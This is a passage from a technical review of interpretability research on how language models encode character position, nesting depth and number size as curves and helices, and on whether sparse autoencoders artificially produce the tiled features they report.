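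Steering experiments provide indirect evidence about whether later layers pull activations back to a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how a language model represents the average of a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Moving activations halfway along a straight line from an average of 300 to one of 700 gave predictions centred near 500 but spread too widely. Moving them along the curve kept the spread close to normal. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar difference for simple sums, such as finding the day four days after Monday. If later layers had pulled the activations back to the curve, the straight path should have worked about as well. However, the midpoint may have been too far from the curve, so smaller displacements would be a fairer test.

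The closest match to a recurrent network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each layer in the loop often settles into its own fixed state, so activity follows a stable cycle. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that some tokens can take more repetitions to settle than others. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), many tokens reached a fixed state, while others followed orbits or drifted steadily. The same patterns appeared whatever the starting state.

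That last result is evidence against a continuous attractor in these models. The final state of an attractor that stores a value must depend on its starting state. A looped model that reaches the same state from any start gets its answer from the input, much as Haiku gets its count from the text. To look for stored values, experimenters could remove the input after a few repetitions, continue the loop and check whether different counts remain distinct.

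## Line position, nesting depth and number size in open-weight models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the character-counting study on it. Several groups have looked for similar codes in open-weight models, which anyone can download. They studied more models and variables but did fewer interventions, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they chose the features or neurons to plot.

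### Line breaks in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. At each line ending, they checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a newline.

| Family | Line breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, Small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
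| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1–78.1% |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-2 XL is much larger than Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data, but they didn't test this by training models on different data. Their score also doesn't penalize newlines predicted in the wrong place, so a model that predicted one after every word would get 100 percent.

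They then trained linear probes to predict the position from each layer's activations. The best R² was 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.852 for Qwen3-8B, 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.363 for GPT-2. If positions were spread evenly along the line, an R² of 0.868 would mean a typical error of about 16 characters, and 0.363 would mean about 35. The best layer always came after the first two, whereas Haiku's count was already accurate in its first two layers.

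Models with higher probe scores did not always predict line breaks better. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m (0.744 against 0.724) but predicted far fewer line breaks. Gemma-3-4B had an R² of only 0.491, although every Gemma-3 model tested predicted at least 63.9 percent of the breaks. Sinii and Balagansky describe the probes as correlational and did not change any activations to test whether the models use the position.

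Using a single line width also makes it hard to tell what a feature responds to. If every line is about 150 characters long, the number of characters since the last break and the number remaining add up to about 150. A feature that peaks at position 140 could therefore respond to a count of 140 or to having about 10 characters left. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using many widths.

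### Features with peaks along the whole line

Sinii and Balagansky looked for localized codes using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, ranking features by how much their average activation varied with position. This criterion doesn't favour rising curves over bumps, and some of the highest-ranked features had clear peaks in the middle of the line, including one in Llama near position 62 and one in Gemma near 69.

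In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. This is weak evidence of tiling, because 20 randomly placed peaks would on average run from about 6 to 143. The same spread appeared in GPT-2, which rarely predicted line breaks and whose features had less regular curves that tended to peak at the ends. The interior bumps in Llama and Gemma are better evidence, and would be more convincing if they also appeared in separate documents, as described earlier.

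Sinii and Balagansky also tested whether the selected features account for the curve of average activations. They projected the averages onto the space spanned by the features' directions, and for Llama and Gemma the projected curve nearly overlapped the original. But the projection ignores when each feature is active, so features with rising curves would give the same result if they spanned the same space. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter test, rebuilding Haiku's curve from the features' actual activations.

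The automatic descriptions that accompany public SAE features often sounded plausible but left out the features' relation to line position, so searching them for "position" would have missed many of these features.

### A period of 155 on lines of 150

T-Tech's web edition of the study also measures rotation. It plots the average activation for each position on the first two principal components and measures the angle of each point around the centre. A straight line fitted to these angles gave periods of 154.7 characters for Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. T-Tech notes that these match the line length.

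One possible reading is that the models represent position on a circle and go round it once per line. However, PCA can produce nearly the same result from a random walk. In the formula given earlier, the first component has twice the amplitude of the second, so the angle at step $t$ of $n$ is

$$\theta(t)=\operatorname{atan2}\left(\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi t}{n},\ \cos\frac{\pi t}{n}\right).$$

The table compares this curve with the models. The total turn is the average turn per step multiplied by 149 steps. The implied turn is the turn expected from the fitted period over the same steps.

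| | Total turn | Implied turn | Fitted period | R² of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 289° | 347° | 154.7 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283° | 348° | 154.2 | 0.977 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262° | 346° | 155.1 | 0.930 |
| GPT-2 | 271° | 303° | 177.1 | 0.894 |
| Random walk of 150 positions | 233° | 292° | 184 | 0.98 |
| Steady circle, one turn per line | 358° | 358° | 150 | 1.00 |

If the angle moved around a circle at a constant rate, the total and implied turns would be equal. In all four models the implied turn is larger, as happens when the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at its ends. The random walk shows the same pattern because its path is an open arc, not a circle. The high R² is also weak evidence of a circle, since the random walk reaches 0.98. GPT-2's fit had an R² of 0.894 even though its angle moved in its main direction at only 57.7 percent of steps.

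The curves from the three stronger models turn further than a random walk, so they have some structure that a random walk lacks. But any smooth open curve would give a fitted period roughly equal to the length of the sampled range.

Lengthening the lines would help distinguish a periodic code from a single turn caused by smoothness, more than shortening them would. If the models have a periodic code with a fixed period of 155 characters, lines of 300 characters should show almost two turns. If the single turn comes from smoothness, there should still be about one turn, and the fitted period should roughly double. Shorter lines would be less informative because PCA centres the data again, and even half of a true circle turns through about 245 degrees when measured from its own mean.

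A doubled period could also mean that the model represents the fraction of the line already filled. Researchers could test this by comparing full activation vectors, without using PCA. Position 75 on a 150-character line should resemble position 75 on a 300-character line if the model counts characters, or position 150 on the longer line if it represents a fraction.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

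In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the findings about character counts extend to other ordered variables in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The variables were the nesting depth of brackets (0–10), the indentation level of Python code (0–5), the row and column of a cell in a table, and the size of a number. For number size, they rounded the base-10 logarithm down, so 1,000 and 9,999 both count as 3.

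They reported that bracket depth and table column lie on one-dimensional curves that features tile like place cells. Their evidence about features comes from public SAEs for the two Gemma models, since none existed for Qwen3-4B. For each variable, they took the 20 features whose average activation varied most with it and called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. The table gives the counts at the layer with the most selective features.

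| Variable | Gemma-2-2B, selective | Gemma-2-2B, monotonic | Gemma-2-9B, selective | Gemma-2-9B, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Indentation | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Table row | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Number size | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The table has no row for table columns, so it can't support the claim that features tile them.

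A selective feature can also peak at an end of the range. A feature that responds only at depth 0 has a peak 11 times its mean, and one that rises with the cube of the depth has a peak 3.6 times its mean, so both would count as selective. The threshold is also harder to meet for variables with fewer values. A feature that responds equally to two neighbouring values and to nothing else would pass for bracket depth, which has 11 values, but fail for indentation, which has six. This could explain part of the difference between those two rows.

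Bassi and Tomar plot three features of Gemma-2-2B as examples of place-cell tiling for bracket depth. One responds at depth 0, one rises with depth and one peaks at the greatest depth. None peaks at an intermediate depth, and all three are compatible with a monotonic code plus a detector for the absence of brackets. The paper also mentions features that peak at specific depths, which would be evidence for tiling if enough of them peaked at intermediate depths. The depth-0 feature also ranks among the top 20 for several other variables, and Bassi and Tomar suggest that it marks the beginning of a structure.

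The average activation vectors support the same conclusion. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for depth 0 differs from the rest, while those for depths 2 to 10 have nearly the same direction. Bassi and Tomar take this as confirmation of a one-dimensional curve with one outlier, partly because the first principal component explains over 90 percent of the variance. But the first component would explain all of the variance if the vectors for depths 1 to 10 were identical and only depth 0 differed. In a localized population code, the vector for depth 3 should resemble the one for depth 4 much more than the one for depth 9. A large component shared by all the vectors could hide such differences, so subtracting the average over depths 1 to 10 and comparing again would be a fairer test.

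Probes for bracket depth were right on 53 to 57 percent of test tokens, compared with at least 99 percent in training. Guessing at random among 11 depths would be right about 9 percent of the time, so the activations contain some information about depth. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned which bracket characters go with which depths in the training data.

This explanation fits poorly with their broader conclusion that clean curves appear when a variable can be read from the token itself. They include bracket depth among these variables, but an opening bracket can occur at any depth, and finding the depth requires counting earlier brackets. If the token did determine the depth, a probe that had learned the association should also have worked on the test data.

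### What attention does with the curves

Bassi and Tomar also looked for the kind of rotation that Haiku's boundary heads perform. For each attention head, they measured the distances between all pairs of average vectors before and after applying the head's query matrix. They defined a twist score as one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. The highest scores for bracket depth were 0.03 to 0.13. For indentation, they were 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models and 0.80 in Qwen3-4B.

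In Qwen3-4B, the heads that twisted the indentation vectors most kept the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For the heads that twisted the number-size vectors most, the correlations were at most 0.23. A random order of six indentation levels would reach 0.77 about one time in ten, so the indentation result is convincing only to the extent that several heads agree. Each correlation also covers only one variable, so a high value doesn't show that a head compares two quantities, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

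Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced each activation's component in the top three principal components with that of a token with a different label. For brackets in Gemma-2-2B, probe accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when they replaced three random directions. Their conference abstract calls this causal confirmation that the subspaces carry task-relevant information. The paper limits the claim to where the information lies, because the experiment measured the probe and not the model's output. A probe that relied on these directions was bound to lose accuracy when they changed.

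### Erratic curves for number size

In the Gemma models, many features were selective for number size, but none were monotonic at any layer, and their tuning curves were erratic. The averages needed four or five principal components and showed no clear order. Even so, probes reached test R² values between 0.54 and 0.69. Bassi and Tomar conclude that number size can be decoded but has no clean curve.

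Part of the disorder may come from the task. Gemma-2-9B processes numbers one digit at a time. At the first digit of 4,271, it hasn't yet received the other three, so it can only estimate the number's size from context. Unless the measurements were all taken at the last digit, they would mix tokens where the size is already determined with tokens where it isn't. Grouping numbers by their logarithm also averages over very different numbers, which would blur the measured response of any neuron tuned to a particular value.

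### Selecting number neurons by their shape

Wu and colleagues' audit of world maps and steering experiments also included a simpler task. They gave 17 models the prompt "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 40 and recorded individual MLP neurons. They did not use an SAE, so any bumps belong to the models' own neurons.

In every model, the best neuron's response correlated with *n* at between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out data. Ranking neurons by linear correlation had returned only monotonic ones, so Wu and colleagues repeated the search with a criterion that allows a peak. They fitted a parabola to each neuron's responses, using even and odd numbers as the two halves of the data, and kept the 30 neurons whose responses it predicted best. They called a neuron bell-shaped if the parabola's R² exceeded a straight line's by more than 0.15 and its turning point lay between 5 and 36.

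This search found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons among all the well-tuned neurons in every model. The number that reached the top 30 depended on the model family.

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of top 30 | Digit–word correlation of bell-shaped neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
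| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

A model can have many bell-shaped neurons and still have a low share of them in its top 30, because its monotonic neurons may fit a parabola even better. The exact shares also depend on the thresholds, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the neurons counted as bell-shaped could have curves that level off without falling, like the example in the section on tests, which would meet both conditions. Others are clearly bell-shaped, such as a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near 18.

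The reason for the family differences is unclear. How a model splits numbers into tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for each number up to 999 and Gemma-2-9B has one for each digit, yet both had a share of 23 percent. The Qwen models were all base models, while most of the others had been further trained as assistants. But phi-4, also a base model, had a share of 27 percent.

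Wu and colleagues also derive which code would be best if a model had to represent number with a single coordinate. Let $\varphi(n)$ rise from 0 to 1 and let the noise be the same everywhere. Neighbouring numbers are then easier to tell apart where $\varphi$ is steeper. If $p(n)$ is how often each number occurs, maximising

$$\int p(n)\,\log \varphi'(n)\,dn \quad\text{with}\quad \int\varphi'(n)\,dn=1$$

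gives $\varphi'(n)=p(n)$. The best code is steepest for the most common numbers. If frequency falls as $1/n$, then $\varphi$ is a logarithm, and the numbers 1 to 10 take up half the space available for 1 to 100.

This argument explains why monotonic tuning might be useful but not why localized tuning would be worse, because it assumes one coordinate from the start and a localized population code uses many. Wu and colleagues therefore treat it as an ideal rather than a description of individual neurons.

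### Digits against words

A neuron that peaks at 17 might respond to the number or only to the characters "17". To find out which, Wu and colleagues also wrote each number as a word and compared each neuron's tuning curves for digits and words.

The bell-shaped neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had average correlations of 0.59 to 0.70, and 73 to 83 percent of these neurons had a correlation above 0.5. The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that peaks near 18 reached 0.96. Most Qwen models scored lower, down to 0.01 for Qwen3-14B, which suggests their bell-shaped neurons respond more to particular tokens.

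These figures are less impressive given that randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had average correlations of 0.30 to 0.51. The bell-shaped neurons exceeded this baseline by a wide margin in Phi but only modestly in Ministral-8B. The comparison may also overstate their advantage, because a randomly chosen neuron often hardly responds to number, so noise lowers its correlation. Monotonic neurons that are equally well tuned would be a stricter baseline.

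The test supports Wu and colleagues' description of these neurons as partly independent of format. The researchers did not change the neurons' activations to see whether the model uses them to compare or calculate numbers.

### A helix for addition

Neither criterion in the audit can detect periodic neurons, because a line has no turning point and a parabola has only one. A neuron that responds to the last digit, for example, peaks four times between 1 and 40. Language models do contain periodic codes for numbers, and there is better evidence that they use these codes than that they use the bell-shaped neurons.

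Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the activations for these numbers grew almost linearly. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each period, also showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

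$$h(a)=C\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big),$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. With a single period this would be an ordinary helix, which circles around while moving steadily along a line.

One test of whether the model uses the helix starts with a problem whose first number is wrong. It replaces the activation at that number with the helix's version of the activation for the right number, then measures how much this raises the model's score for the right answer. Substituting the right number's full original activation gives the largest effect that could be expected in most cases.

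| Task | Original activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| $1.5a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the periodic part of the helix accounted for most of its causal effect, and a smooth polynomial did much worse. In the division task, which depends on rough size, the polynomial did as well as the helix. A control helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the original fit did not succeed merely because it had many parameters. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the helix did worse than an equal number of principal components on three of their six tasks, including division, so the models' number codes contain something the helix does not capture.

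*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) extends the causal evidence to questions about weekdays and months. It trained probes for the periodic components on addition in Llama, then used them without further training to set the phases in these questions to those of a chosen number. This steered the model's answers towards that number.

A peak in a Fourier transform is not enough by itself to show that a model encodes numbers in a form a linear probe can read. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same data. The LSTM had a stronger period-10 component than the transformer, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM better than chance. The probe scored 85 on the transformer,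 where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

For example, the sum of a number's digits rises through each group of ten and then drops, so it has a strong period of 10. But a sum of 6 could come from 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60, which all have different last digits.

### Three shapes from one helix

Monotonic, bell-shaped and periodic neurons can all read from the same activations. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the residual stream. If the stream contains a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark's model of that sum for a single number has the form

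$$c\,n+\sum_{T} c_T\cos\frac{2\pi(n-d_T)}{T},$$

where the weights $c$ and $c_T$ and the offsets $d_T$ differ from neuron to neuron. A neuron that reads only the linear term is monotonic. One that reads only the period-10 term responds to a last digit. One that reads only the period-100 term has a single broad peak between 0 and 99, and a threshold can turn that peak into a localized receptive field. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, the field is about 33 numbers wide.

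The next table applies the two criteria from the number-neuron audit to invented neurons of each kind, using the numbers 1 to 40 and leaving out the threshold.

| What the neuron reads | Shape from 0 to 99 | R² of a line | R² of a parabola | Apparent type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | Rises throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 | Monotonic |
| Period 100, peak at 50 | One bump | 0.98 | 0.99 | Monotonic |
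| Period 100, peak at 18 | One bump | 0.18 | 1.00 | Bell-shaped |
| Period 10, peaks at 2, 12, 22 and so on | Ten bumps | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not selected |

The two neurons with period 100 differ only in where they peak, but one looks monotonic because the test stops at 40. The shares of monotonic and bell-shaped neurons therefore depend on the range of numbers tested as well as on the criterion. A search by Fourier components would have ranked the last neuron near the top.

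Llama 3.1 8B provides some evidence that these codes coexist. Wu and colleagues found both monotonic and bell-shaped neurons in it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found helical activations in the same model. These findings are compatible because one study measured neurons and the other measured the residual stream. But nobody has shown that the bell-shaped neurons get their tuning from the helix. To test this, researchers could remove the period-100 component from the residual stream and check whether the neurons lose their bell-shaped tuning.

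The component with period 100 is the least certain part of the helix. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 repeat at least ten times between 0 and 99, so a smooth curve can't easily reproduce them. A period of 100 completes only one cycle over that range, which makes it almost the same as a broad localized bump. A period of 155 on lines of 150 characters has the same ambiguity. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about slow components and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Only tests on larger numbers could distinguish a periodic component from a bump. In GPT-J, such a test would have to allow for an abrupt change at 100, where the model seems to switch to a different representation for three-digit numbers.

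## Whether sparse autoencoders create the tiling they find

Many of the localized features described so far came from SAEs or crosscoders, which are trained to keep few features active at once. A calculation on a circle, the simplest closed curve, shows how much tiling this pressure toward sparsity can produce by itself.

### Bumps from a plain circle

Suppose that activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary has $K$ features (at least three), whose directions are evenly spaced points on the same circle, with an angle of $s = 360°/K$ between neighbors. Feature activations can't be negative. Which feature activations reconstruct a given point exactly and have the smallest sum?

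If the activations sum to 1, the reconstruction can be any point in the polygon whose corners are the features, but no point outside it. The circle lies outside this polygon except at the corners, so reconstructing any other point on the circle requires a larger sum. As the sum grows, the polygon expands until one of its edges reaches the point. Every point on an edge is a mixture of only the two features at its ends, so the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of activations uses only the two neighbouring features.

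Let $a$ be the angle between the point and a feature's direction. The feature's activation is

$$f(a)=\frac{\sin(s-|a|)}{\sin s}\quad\text{for } |a|\le s,$$

and zero everywhere else. This is a bump-shaped tuning curve that peaks at the feature's own direction and reaches zero at its neighbours' directions. The sum of the two activations is 1 when the point lies on a feature and rises to $1/\cos(s/2)$ midway between two.

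| Features | Width of each receptive field | Largest sum | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.082 | 1.055 |
| 10 | 72° | 1.051 | 1.034 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.009 | 1.006 |

A penalty on the sum of activations favours more features with narrower fields, although each additional feature reduces the penalty by less. Because the circle has no preferred points, rotating all the features by the same angle leaves the average sum unchanged, so the dictionary, not the data, determines where the fields lie. As in the manifold-tiling theorem of Sengupta and colleagues, localized tuning follows from an objective that has no explicit term for it.

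The circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues fits this calculation. In ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features and a penalty on the sum of activations, each feature became active on its own arc of the circle. The loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of features.

Limiting the number of active features, as some SAEs do, can have a similar effect. If only one feature may be active at a time, four features around the circle leave 18 percent of the squared length unexplained on average, and ten leave 3 percent. If two may be active, three or four features reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more doesn't help. The amount of tiling therefore depends on how many active features the SAE can use for each variable.

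### Tiling at the expense of rarer features

A feature that helps to tile a curve isn't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. If variable $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ features represent it, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $L_i$ is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty when the variable is present. The formula assumes that different variables occupy perpendicular subspaces and that no feature serves two of them. Neither is exactly true of real networks.

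Suppose that a circular variable is present in 10 percent of inputs, the penalty weight is 0.1, and the SAE already has ten features for the circle. Adding an eleventh lowers the average sum by about 0.006, which reduces the loss by 0.00006 per input. A feature for an unrelated yes-or-no property would cut the loss from 1 to 0.1 whenever that property is present. The eleventh circle feature therefore reduces the average loss more if the property occurs in fewer than about one input in 15,000, which is true of most English words.

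In the general version, the frequency of the $i$-th most common variable falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each variable falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of features representing it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of variables that the SAE represents grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE ten times as large would represent five times as many variables. In one simulation, where a single common variable had a slowly falling loss and every other variable needed just one feature, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million variables.

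Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs are in this regime, because they know neither exponent. They tried to estimate α from how often features activate in two public SAEs for Gemma. When they sorted the features by frequency, the slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make α negative, a case their analysis doesn't cover.

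SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions had a β of only about 0.05, and their loss was still falling at 10,000 SAE features. However, features in real networks vary in strength as well as in position along a curve. When the points lay at distances from 0.5 to 2 from the origin instead of exactly 1, the loss stopped improving at about two SAE features per dimension, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis.

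This is probably because a narrow receptive field needs a negative bias. For example, suppose a feature responds with $r\cos a-0.81$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin and $a$ is the angle from the feature's centre. At $r=1$ it responds within 36 degrees of its centre, at $r=2$ it responds within 66 degrees, and at $r=0.5$ it never responds. Four features without a bias keep the same broad fields at every distance and reconstruct every point exactly.

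Michaud and colleagues think varying strength is probably the strongest argument against pathological tiling in practice. It also limits what the circle calculation can explain, since an SAE trained on a variable whose strength varies should not produce many narrow fields. But a curve that twists through more dimensions could still have several localized features. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku occupies about six dimensions, so two features per dimension would give twelve, close to the ten that researchers found. This rough match may be a coincidence.

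They also looked directly for features with almost identical directions, and found few in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, each such feature's neighbour was never active in over 250 million tokens. In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of features had very similar neighbours, though these could be duplicates. This test can detect only extreme tiling, because neighbouring features have a similarity of just 0.81 when ten are evenly spaced on a circle, and it takes 26 to reach 0.97.

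### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that a fixed group of features captures a curve or surface spanning $k$ dimensions if the group has at most $k$ features and reconstructs every point. They divide tiling, which uses many more than $k$ features, into two forms. In shattering, each feature covers a different part of the curve, and few are active at once. In dilution, several redundant features are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve.

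Capture provably follows from accurate reconstruction if the dictionary contains $k$ features that span the right subspace and no two features are too similar. For a circle, the similarity must be below 1/3. The theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that already tiles the circle, because its features are much more similar than that. The theorem also assumes an idealized method for choosing activations and allows them to be negative. With non-negative activations, two features can reach only the wedge between their directions, so a circle around the origin needs at least three features.

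To test the distinction where they knew the answer, they built 48 artificial manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once. For each manifold, they then selected about as many features as the manifold had dimensions and measured how well those features alone reconstructed its contribution.

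This score peaked when about four features were active. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds across unrelated groups of features, and with many more, redundant features diluted them. This peak is puzzling because four active features would give each of the four manifolds only one, and most of these shapes need two to four dimensions. In a separate analysis of which features were active together, the manifolds stood out most clearly at about 8 to 16 active features, which fits the definition of capture better.

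### Tiling in Llama 3.1 8B

The same researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. One type penalises the sum of activations. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of features. Each SAE had 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

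Bhalla and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on nine variables, including temperature, age, colour, day of the week and year. As they allowed more features for each variable, the reconstruction of its curve or surface improved, then levelled off at a number of features well above the dimension of that curve or surface. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. The published plot averages over variables and SAE types, so it could hide a case where one type of SAE captures a variable with few features.

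Individual features reconstructed local patches, and together they approximated each curve. This is less direct evidence of localized coding for some variables than for others. Days of the week are seven separate words, so an SAE could learn one feature for each even if the days did not lie on a circle. Temperature is a better case because it has many ordered values.

The year features described earlier help separate the SAE's contribution from the model's. A last-digit feature responds to 1987 and 1997 but not to 1992, which could not happen if the SAE only divided the sequence of years into neighbouring stretches. Years with the same last digit must therefore lie close together along some directions in the model's activations, as they would on a circle with a period of ten. The sparsity penalty can explain why each feature responds to one small region of activation space, but the model's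 geometry determines which years fall within it.

Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the three-dimensional space that contains the days of the week and coloured each point by its most active SAE feature. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on the sum of feature activations separated them with straight boundaries. The exact edges of a feature's receptive field therefore depend partly on the type of SAE.

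### Finding the features that belong together

If many features represent one curve, a researcher who doesn't already know the variable has to work out which ones to group. Similar directions are a poor guide, because the features that capture a plane can be perpendicular, and features on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the pattern of activity. They recorded each feature as active ($s_i=1$) or inactive ($s_i=-1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

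$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together after accounting for all the others, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Ordinary correlation doesn't control for the other features, so two features may be correlated only because both tend to be active with a third.

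The signs of the couplings should also indicate how an SAE represents a manifold. Captured manifolds should have mostly positive couplings, shattered ones mostly negative, and diluted ones a mixture, but the last two categories overlap in practice. Suppose ten features tile a circle with two active at each point, and couplings are positive between neighbours and negative between all other pairs. Of the 45 pairs, 10 are positive and 35 negative, so the average sign is −0.56. Bhalla and colleagues classify groups by whether this average passes a threshold. This standard localized code would count as shattered with a threshold of 0.5 but diluted with a threshold of 0.6.

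They compared five ways of measuring whether features belong together, using the three best features for each of three variables. The Ising couplings and the probability of being active together separated the variables most clearly, while similarity of direction did not separate them. This was a small test, with only nine features. They then applied the method without labels to a Llama BatchTopK SAE that has 32,768 features, and so over 500 million possible pairs. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

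Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several variables blur the statistics. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models "without great success". In their artificial data of 64 lines and 64 curved shapes, grouping features by partial correlation recovered the shapes with an average R² of 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, that average fell to 0.59, and the average for a second grouping method fell from 0.60 to 0.41. Variables in real text also occur together, as temperatures and months do.

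### Curves that need no dictionary

The best evidence that the structure belongs to the model comes from methods that don't use a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's character-count curve in the principal components of average activations, and Bhalla and colleagues used the same method to find curves for their variables in Llama. PCA can produce waves from data that is merely smooth, but it has no sparsity term, so it can't create localized features.

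These curves probably come from the statistics of text. Bhalla and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024) and Modell and colleagues (2025) for the finding that language models represent periodic concepts, such as days of the week, on circles. They also build on *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada and colleagues, 2026), which relates curved geometries to symmetries in the data.

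An invented example shows how such a symmetry can produce a circle. Suppose that the contexts in which people mention two days of the week have a similarity of 0.5 if the days are adjacent, 0.2 if they are two days apart and 0.1 if they are three apart. The symmetry is that similarity depends only on the distance between the days, so Monday is to Tuesday as Saturday is to Sunday. Vectors with these similarities have sine and cosine waves around the week as their principal components. After subtracting the average, the slowest pair of waves holds

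$$\frac{2\times1.354}{4.4}\approx 62\%$$

of the variance. A model with only two dimensions to spare for the differences between days would do best to place them on a circle.

The same circle would appear in a table of these similarities, so finding it in a model shows only that the model has learned the statistics. It wouldn't appear among random word vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another in thousands of dimensions. In this sense the circle is a property of the trained model, although the model learned it from its training text.

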